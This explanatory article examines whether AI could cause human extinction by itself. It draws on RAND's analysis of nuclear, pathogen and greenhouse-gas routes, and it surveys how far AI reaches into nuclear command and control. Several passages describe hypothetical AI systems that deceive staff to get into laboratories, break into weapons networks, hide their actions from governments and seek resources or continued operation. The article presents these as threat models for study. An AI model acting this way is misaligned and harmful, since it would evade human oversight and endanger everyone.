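# Could AI cause human extinction by itself, and does it matter who gave it access?

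## What would it mean for AI to cause human extinction by itself?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people normally need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, writing a program or planning a series of steps. People have feared that such systems could escape human control for about as long as computers have existed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, traces this fear to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing.

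The stronger fear, that AI could end the human species, reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but leaders of Meta did not.

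The sentence doesn't say how the extinction would happen. One signatory could have had in mind a machine that turns against humanity, another a terrorist with a very capable AI assistant, and a third an army that automated too much. People have argued ever since about which of these to take seriously. Some hold that AI could cause human extinction on its own. Others reply that software can't hurt anyone until people connect it to weapons, laboratories or factories. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because people use "extinction" loosely and partly because "by itself" has more than one meaning.

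### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Human extinction means the death of every human being. A plague that killed seven billion people would not be extinction, because about a billion people would survive.

Researchers use "existential" for a wider class of disasters than extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, defines an existential risk as one that could either end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently ruin its prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the class into extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost all real influence over where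 civilisation is going.

These outcomes can overlap, but none automatically leads to another. A collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable. Disempowerment could happen gradually and without a disaster, through many choices to let machines decide, each sensible at the time. Extinction is the hardest to cause, because people live in so many places and depend on modern infrastructure to such different degrees. Someone who shows that AI could bring down power grids and governments still has to explain why people in remote farming villages would also die.

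A little probability makes the gap visible. Let F be some disaster that AI sets off, and let Q be the chance that humanity escapes extinction once F has happened. The chance of extinction by that route is

P(extinction and F) = P(F) × (1 − Q)

Evidence that AI systems can attack infrastructure bears on P(F) but may not change Q. Suppose, for illustration, that P(F) is 10% and Q is 99%. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.1%, and doubling P(F) raises it to 0.2%. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose notation this is, don't estimate either quantity. They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, since nobody has shown that the three are independent.

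Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, tend not to separate extinction from other outcomes. Journalists returned to these estimates in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic said openly that AI might kill everyone within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives figures from 10% to 99.99%, the highest from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, with Elon Musk at around 20%. But some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction. Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but says that anybody who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

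### Kinds of AI, and what they can reach

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or sorting radar signals into aircraft, birds and weather. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not plan for. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, write essays, find faults in software and answer questions about chemistry.

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little human approval along the way. An agent asked to repair a company's website might read the code, change some files, test the result and pass part of the job to a second agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the ability to adapt when the outcome of a step is uncertain, which a script that runs the same commands every night lacks.

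Access is any channel through which an AI system can affect the world: software permissions, machines, money, or people who act on its output. Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for resources and channels such as an internet connection, and use "permissions" for authorisation to do particular things, such as make payments. The broad sense suits the question of extinction better, because a system that cannot send commands may still influence an official who trusts its advice. Systems of similar ability can have very different access. A customer-service chatbot can do little except talk, whereas a system with an account at a cloud-computing company has an opportunity to start up new computers and copy itself onto them.

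People grant access deliberately or carelessly, as when an office manager gives an agent the login for the company's bank account. A system acquires access when it gets in without authorisation, by breaking in or by deceiving someone. The two are hard to tell apart when a deceptive system gets access from a careless person, and most of the argument about blame concerns such cases.

Harm from AI can start with misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI, such as when a criminal has a model write malware. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to go to that place rather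 than to the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training.

Misalignment in a much more capable system could lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a setting in which they "have or can gain" the access to do harm. The last condition covers both systems that someone has given access and systems that can gain it, possibly without anyone's permission.

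### Four readings of "by itself"

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers imagined futures in which all or almost all humans are killed, a slightly looser standard than extinction. It sorts them by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. Intention is part of what people mean by "by itself", but the phrase can also refer to access, to help, or to the weapon, which this classification leaves out. The four readings below are working distinctions, not established terms in the field.

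1. **No human intends the outcome.** Nobody wants everyone dead. A general who means to destroy an enemy and ends up destroying humanity has not intended extinction. Critch and Tsimerman would file that case under intentional killing, on the model of the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so their count differs from this one.
2. **No human grants the decisive access.** People may have given the system an email account and a budget. They did not give it the particular access that proved fatal.
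3. **No human helps at any step.** This covers people who help without knowing it. Taken literally, no AI could ever qualify, since people build the computers and the power stations. The reading makes sense only if building and powering the system do not count as help and everything beyond that does. Granting the decisive access then counts, so whatever passes this test also passes the second.
4. **The system uses no weapon or hazard that people made.** Existing nuclear warheads fail this test. A new pathogen that the system designed and produced would pass it.

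The readings give different answers when applied to specific cases. In the table, "yes" means that AI caused the extinction by itself under that reading, assuming each imagined route ended with everyone dead.

| Imagined route | No human intends it | No human grants the decisive access | No human helps | No human-made weapon or hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government puts an AI system in charge of its missiles, and a false alarm starts a war | Yes | No | No | No |
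| An AI agent breaks into a weapons network, unaided, and fires | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI agent tricks staff into letting it run an automated laboratory, where it makes a new pathogen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People give robots jobs, land and political office, and farming comes to an end | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A small group orders an AI agent to kill everyone; it breaks in wherever it needs to and creates a new hazard | No | Yes | No | Yes |

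The missile case causes the most confusion. The sceptic who says that people would have had to hand over the weapons and the alarmed researcher who says that nobody would have wanted the result are both right.

The robot case is Critch and Tsimerman's example of a killing that nobody intends. In their story, humanoid robots become common from 2027, win legal rights, take over most work and eventually hold elected office. Solar panels replace farmland because selling to machines is more profitable, and most of the remaining people starve. The timeline looks too fast, and they present the story as a possibility, not a forecast. Still, it shows that people could grant all the access openly and legally without any of them intending extinction.

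None of the five cases has a "yes" in every column. A case that did would involve an AI system that nobody had instructed to kill, that obtained its own access, had no willing or unwitting accomplices, and made its own means of killing. Someone can completely reject that scenario and still think extinction from AI is a serious risk.

### The RAND study

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, examined the physical side of the question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by its researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer later described the research for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article that misdates the 2023 statement to 2024.

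The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and by Vermeer's account they began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this, which would take only one convincing scenario. However many scenarios failed, the hypothesis would remain unproved, because the next one might work.

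The researchers also counted only the death of every human as extinction, so societal collapse was not enough. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, because nobody knows what future systems will pursue, but anyone can look up the number of warheads and where people live. Because the study leaves out intent, it gives no probability of extinction. Vermeer doubts that the usual forecasts, often between 0 and 10% by 2100, are much use to policymakers.

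The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, which here means making and releasing gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. They concluded mainly that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but not out of the question. According to passages from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war and could not rule it out for pathogens. They considered geoengineering a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, although they could not see clearly how AI would be instrumental in it.

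They also concluded that extinction in these three scenarios is plausible only if some actor deliberately seeks it. An accident might kill billions, but to cause extinction, somebody or something would then have to go after the communities that had cut themselves off. This finding applies only to the three scenarios the team studied. They did not study Critch and Tsimerman's robot economy, in which nobody sets out to exterminate anyone.

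From the scenarios the researchers drew four things an AI system would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the key physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch missiles or the plants that make chemicals;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

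The objective could come from a person, which would be misuse, or from misalignment, so the first requirement can be met whether or not a person intended extinction. The objective also would not have to involve anything like hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may seek resources or continued operation because these help with some other task. A system could come to aim at extinction for the same reason.

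Readers have most often misunderstood the requirement that AI control physical systems. The Sociable concluded from the nuclear chapter that humans would have to give AI decision-making powers, that the AI would have to deceive them, and that it would also have to be given access to the launch systems. The report treats these as separate routes, in which a government deliberately brings AI into the decision, false information misleads the people who decide, or an AI takes control without authorisation. Only the first route starts with people handing over the decision. An AI could meet the requirement whether it was given access or acquired it.

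The requirement to persuade people implies that the RAND team thinks an AI system would need human help at some point, even if the people helping didn't know what they were contributing to. On the strictest reading about people's involvement, then, the team's answer is that AI could not cause extinction by itself. But that answer is conditional, because the team says an AI in the pathogen scenario would need either human assistance or generally capable robots, and the same robots would also do much to meet the fourth requirement.

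## Which means could kill everyone, even with full access?

Suppose an AI system already has every form of access it could use. It can launch all the world's nuclear weapons, run any laboratory and direct any chemical plant, and nobody can stop it. Most disputes about AI risk concern whether this could ever happen. The narrower question here is whether everyone would die if it did, which depends on physics, disease and geography. The RAND team asked this about nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate overheating of the planet, and reached a different answer for each.

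About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. If we take 5,000 as a working figure, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million. To rebuild the population, the survivors would need to live near one another, include enough people young enough to have children, and be able to feed themselves, so 5,000 people scattered singly across six continents would probably die out.

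### Blast and fallout

When a nuclear weapon explodes in the lower atmosphere, about half of its energy goes into a shock wave, 35% into heat and 15% into radiation, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The heat arrives first and can burn people and start fires many kilometres away. The shock wave follows and knocks down buildings.

The study gives the distance at which the shock wave still causes heavy damage to buildings, which it takes to be where the pressure rises 140 kilopascals above normal. For a weapon with an explosive yield of W kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT), the distance is

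d ≈ 0.28 km × W^(1/3)

The distance at which a nuclear weapon causes heavy damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so large weapons destroy less area per unit of energy than small ones. A one-megaton weapon releases a thousand times as much energy as a one-kiloton weapon, but it causes heavy damage only ten times as far away, across an area a hundred times as large. Much of the extra energy goes up into the air.

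The National Academies estimate that the world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023, down from 65,000 in 1985. The table shows how much land their circles of heavy damage would cover if every warhead had the same yield, all of them exploded, and no two circles overlapped. The world has about 149 million square kilometres of land.

| Yield of each warhead | Radius of heavy blast damage | Area per warhead | Area for 12,500 warheads | Share of the world's land |
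|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kilotons | 0.76 km | 1.8 km² | 23,000 km² | 0.02% |
| 100 kilotons | 1.30 km | 5.3 km² | 66,000 km² | 0.04% |
| 500 kilotons | 2.23 km | 15.6 km² | 195,000 km² | 0.13% |
| 1 megaton | 2.80 km | 24.6 km² | 308,000 km² | 0.21% |

Even the bottom row, which assumes a more powerful stockpile than the real one, gives an area only slightly larger than Italy. For the circles to cover all the land, each would need a radius of about 62 kilometres.

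The share of people killed would be far larger than the share of land hit, because people live close together. At 10,000 people per square kilometre, the density of a crowded city, 308,000 square kilometres would hold about 3 billion people. Burns and fires would also kill people well outside the zone of heavy blast damage. Even if every warhead killed everyone within ten kilometres, those circles would cover only 2.6% of the land, although billions could die on the first day. This is why Vermeer thinks the explosions could not reach everybody directly.

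Radioactive fallout reaches further. An explosion at or near the ground draws soil and debris up into the fireball, where they mix with radioactive material from the weapon. The larger particles mostly come down within 24 hours, but the smaller ones can stay up much longer and drift around the world, losing radioactivity as they go. Explosions higher up flatten a wider area but generally produce much less fallout, so an attacker cannot maximize both with the same warhead. According to Vermeer, the world does not have enough warheads to fully irradiate all usable farmland.

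The National Academies' study can't be used to check this conclusion, because Congress asked only about "non-fallout atmospheric effects" (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

### Nuclear winter

Smoke is the main reason to think a nuclear war could kill people far from any target. Strictly, nuclear winter is global cooling so severe that summers become as cold as winters, though *Public health and nuclear winter* also uses the term for milder cooling, less rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. Nuclear winter would come about in five steps.

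1. Heat and blast start fires in cities and industrial areas. Where there is enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires merge into a firestorm, with a tall column of hot air above it.
2. The column carries soot upwards. Soot that stays in the lower atmosphere washes out or settles within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the clouds, meets no rain and can remain for years.
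3. Sunlight heats the dark soot, which warms the air around it and rises further. Winds spread it around the globe.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground. Cooling begins within weeks and is deepest two to three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of this research. Both hemispheres cool.
5. Growing seasons shorten, rainfall changes and harvests fail. People starve, including in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

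Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the deaths in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They modelled how soot from burning targets would affect the climate, and how the changed climate would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and do little to adapt, and later researchers have found that many of the deaths would be preventable.

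In a separate simulation, 150 to 165 million tonnes of soot in the air would cut world maize production by 80%, and the effects would last seven to twelve years, according to Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes*.

Five billion deaths would be by far the worst event in history, but would leave about 3 billion people alive. Famine also becomes less deadly as it goes on, because fewer people share the remaining food. If world food production fell by 99%, the last 1% could still feed about 80 million people, provided they could get to it. Cold, disease and fighting over food would reduce that number, perhaps drastically, but they would have to kill more than 99.99% of those 80 million to leave fewer than 5,000 alive.

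RAND also compared nuclear war with the asteroid, about ten kilometres across, that struck the Earth 66 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs. Vermeer writes that an AI could explode the weapons over the places with the most fuel to burn and still produce less ash than the asteroid did. But nobody knows how much ash it would take to kill every human, so a smaller disaster than the asteroid might, in principle, be enough. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that humanity might survive a similar impact but that the risk of extinction would be high, while other scholars expect some populations to survive. However, humans did survive the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago, and recent evidence has weakened the old belief that it almost wiped them out.

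Scientists also disagree about the soot. In 2019, Reisner and colleagues published a rival model in which fires produce less soot and spread it less widely, which would make the cooling milder. The National Academies committee reviewed the existing research but didn't settle the disagreement. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate the results of particular wars. It considered the behaviour of the climate fairly well understood, but had much less confidence in predictions of how cities would burn, how a war would unfold and how societies would respond. Each step depends on the one before, so the uncertainty accumulates and is greatest for the number of deaths.

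The committee's scenarios are also quite different from RAND's. Its largest involves 2,000 warheads, mostly aimed at military targets, because the committee was imagining a war that governments might actually fight. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that researchers were advised at the launch to concentrate less on extreme cases. That is sensible for most purposes, but not for studying extinction, which is an extreme case. An attacker who wanted everybody dead would use about six times as many warheads and would choose targets for that purpose. The cooling might not increase sixfold, however, because the National Academies point out that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

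The case against extinction by nuclear war is good but not conclusive, and the RAND team is cautious about it. Vermeer says that a war using every warhead would "most likely" fall short of extinction. Its report concludes that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, quotes that line in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) and finds it "hardly comforting".

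RAND itself gives a further reason for doubt. In a passage that The Sociable reproduces, it warns that the risk of extinction may be high even if a viable population survives, because so few people would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". *Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, the chance over 10,000 years is at most about 1.1%. For most of that time people lived in small groups with simple tools, so their record is relevant to a world with few survivors. But they did not have to start on ruined land, and they knew how to live without industry. The real risk would be higher than 1.1%, by an amount that nobody can calculate, though it would still take another disaster after the nuclear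 war to kill the survivors.

### Pathogens

Unlike a bomb, an engineered pathogen copies itself and spreads from person to person, so the size of the stockpile does not limit how many people it can kill. The death toll depends on how deadly the pathogen is and whom it reaches.

Vermeer's example is an imaginary pathogen that kills 99.99% of humanity. That sounds like extinction, but it would leave about 820,000 people alive.

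| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 8,200,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the share killed would have to exceed

1 − 5,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99994%

No disease in human history has come close to killing everyone. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The worst case in *Extinction of the human species* is the series of epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. The review describes a natural pandemic as very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and its author knows of no credible work that describes how one could be.

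An engineered pathogen would not have to resemble a natural one, so history is a weaker guide here. But the arithmetic still applies. Let *a* be the share of humanity that the disease reaches and *f* the share of those people whom it kills. Then

survivors = 8.2 billion × (1 − *a* × *f*)

If *f* is 100%, the disease kills everyone who catches it, and the only survivors are the people it never reached. If it reaches 99.99% of humanity, 820,000 people are still alive, and making the disease deadlier can't reduce that number.

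Isolated communities are therefore the main obstacle. Some people live on remote islands, in Arctic settlements or in forests where they avoid outsiders, and others are at sea or at polar research stations. Many more would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, which Vermeer considers inevitable in a pandemic that threatened the species. A more obviously deadly disease would give people more reason to close their roads and harbours.

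Survivors in isolated places would also be better placed to recover than one would expect from their numbers alone. If 820,000 people survived because they were resistant to the disease, and they were spread evenly through the population, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor and a city of ten million would have a thousand, living among the dead without running water or electricity. Some of these people might find each other, but many would not. An island of 5,000 that the disease never reached would keep its families, boats, fields and customs. The island might matter more to the future of the species than a much larger number of scattered individuals.

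RAND still treats this route as plausible, for two reasons Vermeer gives in Scientific American. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that together killed nearly everyone infected. It also thought AI could spread them quickly around the world, leaving people less time to isolate themselves. The attacker would still have to infect people who were already out of reach, or kill them in some other way, and RAND found this step the hardest to establish.

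The full report, as The Sociable quotes it, is more cautious than Vermeer's article and only declines to rule out extinction. That is an admission of ignorance, which is easy to mistake for evidence that extinction could happen. RAND found no barrier that would certainly stop a pathogen from killing everyone, but it didn't show that a pathogen could do so. For nuclear weapons, it found several barriers that would probably prevent extinction.

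Other experts' estimates differ widely. *Extinction of the human species* cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who call the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", and Ord, whose estimate for the coming century is as high as 1 in 30. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimate is too high. These estimates include the chance that nobody ever makes or releases such a pathogen, so they don't measure how likely an attempt would be to succeed. The probability must be higher if we assume full access and a determined attacker, but it could still be small.

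### Greenhouse gases

Climate change is already killing people, and severe warming could kill many more through heat, drought and crop failure. It could cause extinction only if no place on Earth remained habitable.

Carbon dioxide is poorly suited to this, because each further degree takes more of it than the last. Scientists describe its effect by the warming that results from a doubling of its concentration, called climate sensitivity. If S is the sensitivity, C the concentration and C₀ the concentration before industry, about 280 parts per million, the eventual warming is roughly

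ΔT ≈ S × log₂(C / C₀)

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the likely range of S, the warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, at 2.5 to 4 °C, according to *Extinction of the human species*. A doubling to 560 parts per million would therefore cause that much warming, and a second doubling, to 1,120, would bring the total to 5 to 8 °C. The second doubling takes twice as much additional carbon dioxide as the first to cause the same warming.

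If the world were 8 °C warmer, large parts of the tropics might become too hot to live in. But cold regions would remain, and Vermeer expects that people would move as far as the poles if they had to. Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who write about the long-term future, also conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low.

Luke Kemp and colleagues, however, complain that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". A climate model published in 2019 may be an example. At 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, certain low clouds that reflect sunlight broke up in the simulation and added another 8 °C. Together with the warming from the formula, that would make roughly 14 to 17 °C. The modellers stress that the result is very uncertain, but it shows that the formula may fail at high concentrations, and that Ord and MacAskill's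 confidence depends partly on the world never reaching them.

RAND's third case relies on gases that industry can produce and that trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide. They also stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth too hot for people to live on, leaving no refuge even at the poles or on isolated islands. This is the only one of the three means that would kill people wherever they were, which explains why the team saw it as the best candidate for disproving its hypothesis.

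People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so 300 million tonnes is less than 1% of one year's emissions. Vermeer points out that it's also less than the amount of plastic the world makes in a year, and argues that modern industry could produce the necessary amount.

The project would still be enormous. To make 300 million tonnes in ten years, plants would have to produce about 82,000 tonnes every day, roughly a large cargo ship's load, or about 27,000 tonnes a day if the work were spread over thirty years. They would need raw materials, electricity, storage and transport on the same scale. Unless robots did everything, the project would also need thousands of workers, who would have to believe they were working on something else.

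The attacker would have to hide all this from governments for years. Gas that escaped would stay in the air and show up in atmospheric scientists' measurements, and an attacker who stored the gas instead would have a growing stockpile to conceal. According to The Sociable, the RAND team thought an AI would also have to obscure the effects of its actions. The effects might be the hardest to hide, since people everywhere would notice the climate warming much faster than it should.

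Heat would not kill everyone at once, so the outcome would depend on how soon people discovered the plants. If they discovered them early, they could shut them down and the world would have a serious but limited problem. Closing the plants later would not remove the gases already released, which last for centuries. People might then try to block some of the sunlight or live in sealed, cooled shelters, but Vermeer does not discuss whether either could keep a small population alive. He claims that no natural refuge would remain, which is slightly weaker than saying that everyone would certainly die.

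Full access is also a much bigger assumption in this case than in the nuclear one. An attacker who controlled a missile force for an hour could start a nuclear war. Here, the attacker would need to direct a large part of the world's chemical industry for years, against the wishes of the people who own and regulate it.

### Combined attacks and unknown means

The RAND report says that a capable attacker might use several of these means together, and that a pathogen might not need to be as deadly if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered. The disease would reach far more people than the warheads could, and the warheads could kill people who had escaped infection. But *Extinction of the human species* calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined. Small groups in remote places are hard to infect, and too numerous and scattered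 to be good targets for missiles.

RAND's list of means may also be incomplete. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to three already known methods. This is a fair criticism of any claim that AI could not kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* similarly suggests that technologies that don't exist yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. But an appeal to unknown technology can't be tested, and it would support almost any prediction about a sufficiently capable machine. RAND's negative findings are better understood as findings about nuclear weapons and ordinary warming than about AI in general.

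An AI that took control of nuclear missiles, as many people fear, might leave billions dead or starving, but that control alone would probably not be enough to cause extinction. In the earlier formula, it would raise P(F), the chance of the disaster, almost to certainty. It would affect Q, the chance that humanity escapes extinction afterwards, much less, because Q depends on how far soot spreads, how much food still grows and how many people live far from any target. The AI could also use each warhead only once, and after the last had exploded, control of the launchers would give it no further way to harm the survivors.

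## How much access to nuclear launch do AI systems have?

How close any AI system is to taking over nuclear missiles depends on nuclear command and control, which specialists often call NC3 (the third C stands for communications). It consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

As far as outsiders can tell, no AI system today can order or carry out a nuclear launch. The closest thing to an exception is a system Soviet engineers built decades before modern AI. But in a broad sense, an AI system also has access if people act on its output. AI has begun to supply some of the information that officers and leaders rely on, so a system with no connection to any missile may still inform the person who can order a launch.

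### From sensor to missile

No government publishes its full launch procedure, though the outline of the American one has been public for decades. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveys where the three countries' forces use AI, based on official documents and technical, industry and press reports.

The satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground track whatever rises above the horizon. Computers have long done most of this work, because nobody could pick out a missile from the raw signals by eye. Using machine learning to sort the signals is newer. Saalman lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese equipment thought to use AI. The main safeguard at this stage is that heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so the same fault probably won't affect both.

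Officers then have to judge whether the attack is real. They compare the sensors' readings with one another and with the other side's recent behaviour, knowing that the equipment has raised false alarms before. US Strategic Command, which directs the American nuclear forces, wants AI to speed up this work. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, testified in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said the command still had a gap to bridge before its nuclear systems adopted AI, which suggests that they contained little of it at the time.

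His successor went further a year later, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped staff interpret huge streams of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The commander's description could cover anything from attack warnings to maintenance records.

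If the officers take the alarm seriously, they connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and detecting and assessing it takes part of that time, so the president may have only minutes to decide. The advisers offer plans that military staff drew up in advance, with targets that Strategic Command and other commands had chosen and vetted.

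Christopher Ford, who oversaw arms control at the US State Department in 2020, suspects that this menu is quite limited. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026), he suggests that an AI tool could quickly work out what would happen if the president wanted to spare some targets and add others. Kimball wants governments to rule out this use. Both men discuss it as a future possibility.

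An American president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers can argue, but none has a veto. In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, and Saalman cites research suggesting that its orders would probably go straight to the launch units. That would save time but leave fewer people who could object. In India, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. A second council, under the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its instructions.

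The president's choice still has to reach the people who can act on it. The president uses a code to prove their identity, and staff at a command centre turn the choice into a short encoded message. The US Air Force treats its part of the equipment that carries these messages, mostly terminals and radios, as a single weapon system, the AN/USQ-225. Saalman lists it among the systems in which AI may help find faults.

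AI also helps protect nuclear communications from hackers, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). Neither job involves writing launch orders, and a program without the codes could not produce a valid one. But security software often needs broad permissions on the network it guards, so this use might bring AI closer to the launch message than an advisory tool would.

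Crews make the last check by comparing the codes in the message with codes they hold. No single person can launch a missile, and at an American missile base two officers have to act together. After launch, machines take over completely, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. AI has a role at this stage too, and Saalman cites the guidance of China's DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Such software may affect where a missile lands, but not whether it is launched.

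Based on public evidence, AI is most involved early in the chain, when people gather and interpret information, and least involved when they give and carry out the launch order.

### How far the Pentagon has gone

Outsiders disagree about how fast this is changing. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, ordinary operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence and planning for operations in Iran.

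Kimball's organisation, the Arms Control Association, is more alarmed. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, an August 2026 letter to supporters, he wrote that nuclear-armed states were rapidly bringing AI into their nuclear operations. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another non-profit, takes a position in between. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she writes that AI is "already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise", and mentions intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

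Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Scharre and Depp, who know the Pentagon well, describe its priorities. Kimball and Williams also include the intelligence and conventional systems that surround the nuclear ones. This matters because, as Kimball points out, the Pentagon plans to join its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. An AI tool that officers adopted for conventional war could then end up informing nuclear decisions. People would have granted that access through carelessness, without anyone proposing to put AI in charge of anything nuclear.

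Other countries are harder to judge. Saalman found that China and India publish far less than the United States about how they control their weapons, and Indian diplomats refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with her.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that a surprise attack might kill them before they could order retaliation, so Soviet engineers built Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand. Ford writes that it was "apparently designed" to launch the remaining Soviet arsenal once sensors had confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system had lost contact with the General Staff, the military high command. He calls it a "killer nuclear robot" that already exists.

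Former Soviet officers have described a less automatic system. In their accounts, leaders have to switch it on during a crisis. If it then detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the General Staff, it transfers authority to a small crew in a deep bunker, and the crew decides whether to send the launch order.

If Ford is right, a government has already given a machine decisive access to its nuclear weapons. If the officers are right, the Soviet leadership delegated the decision to junior officers and used a machine to signal when it had passed to them. The system may also have had a fully automatic mode that the officers did not know about or chose not to mention. Ford believes Russia still keeps Perimeter in service, though he qualifies this with "as far as I know", and outsiders cannot check whether Russia has modernised it.

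Even in the more alarming version, Perimeter is far from an AI that could start a nuclear war on its own initiative. It follows a short list of conditions its designers wrote, one of which is that nuclear weapons have already exploded on Soviet soil. A false radar image would not be enough to trigger it, but a limited nuclear attack that also happened to cut communications might be, and Perimeter could then turn that attack into a much larger war.

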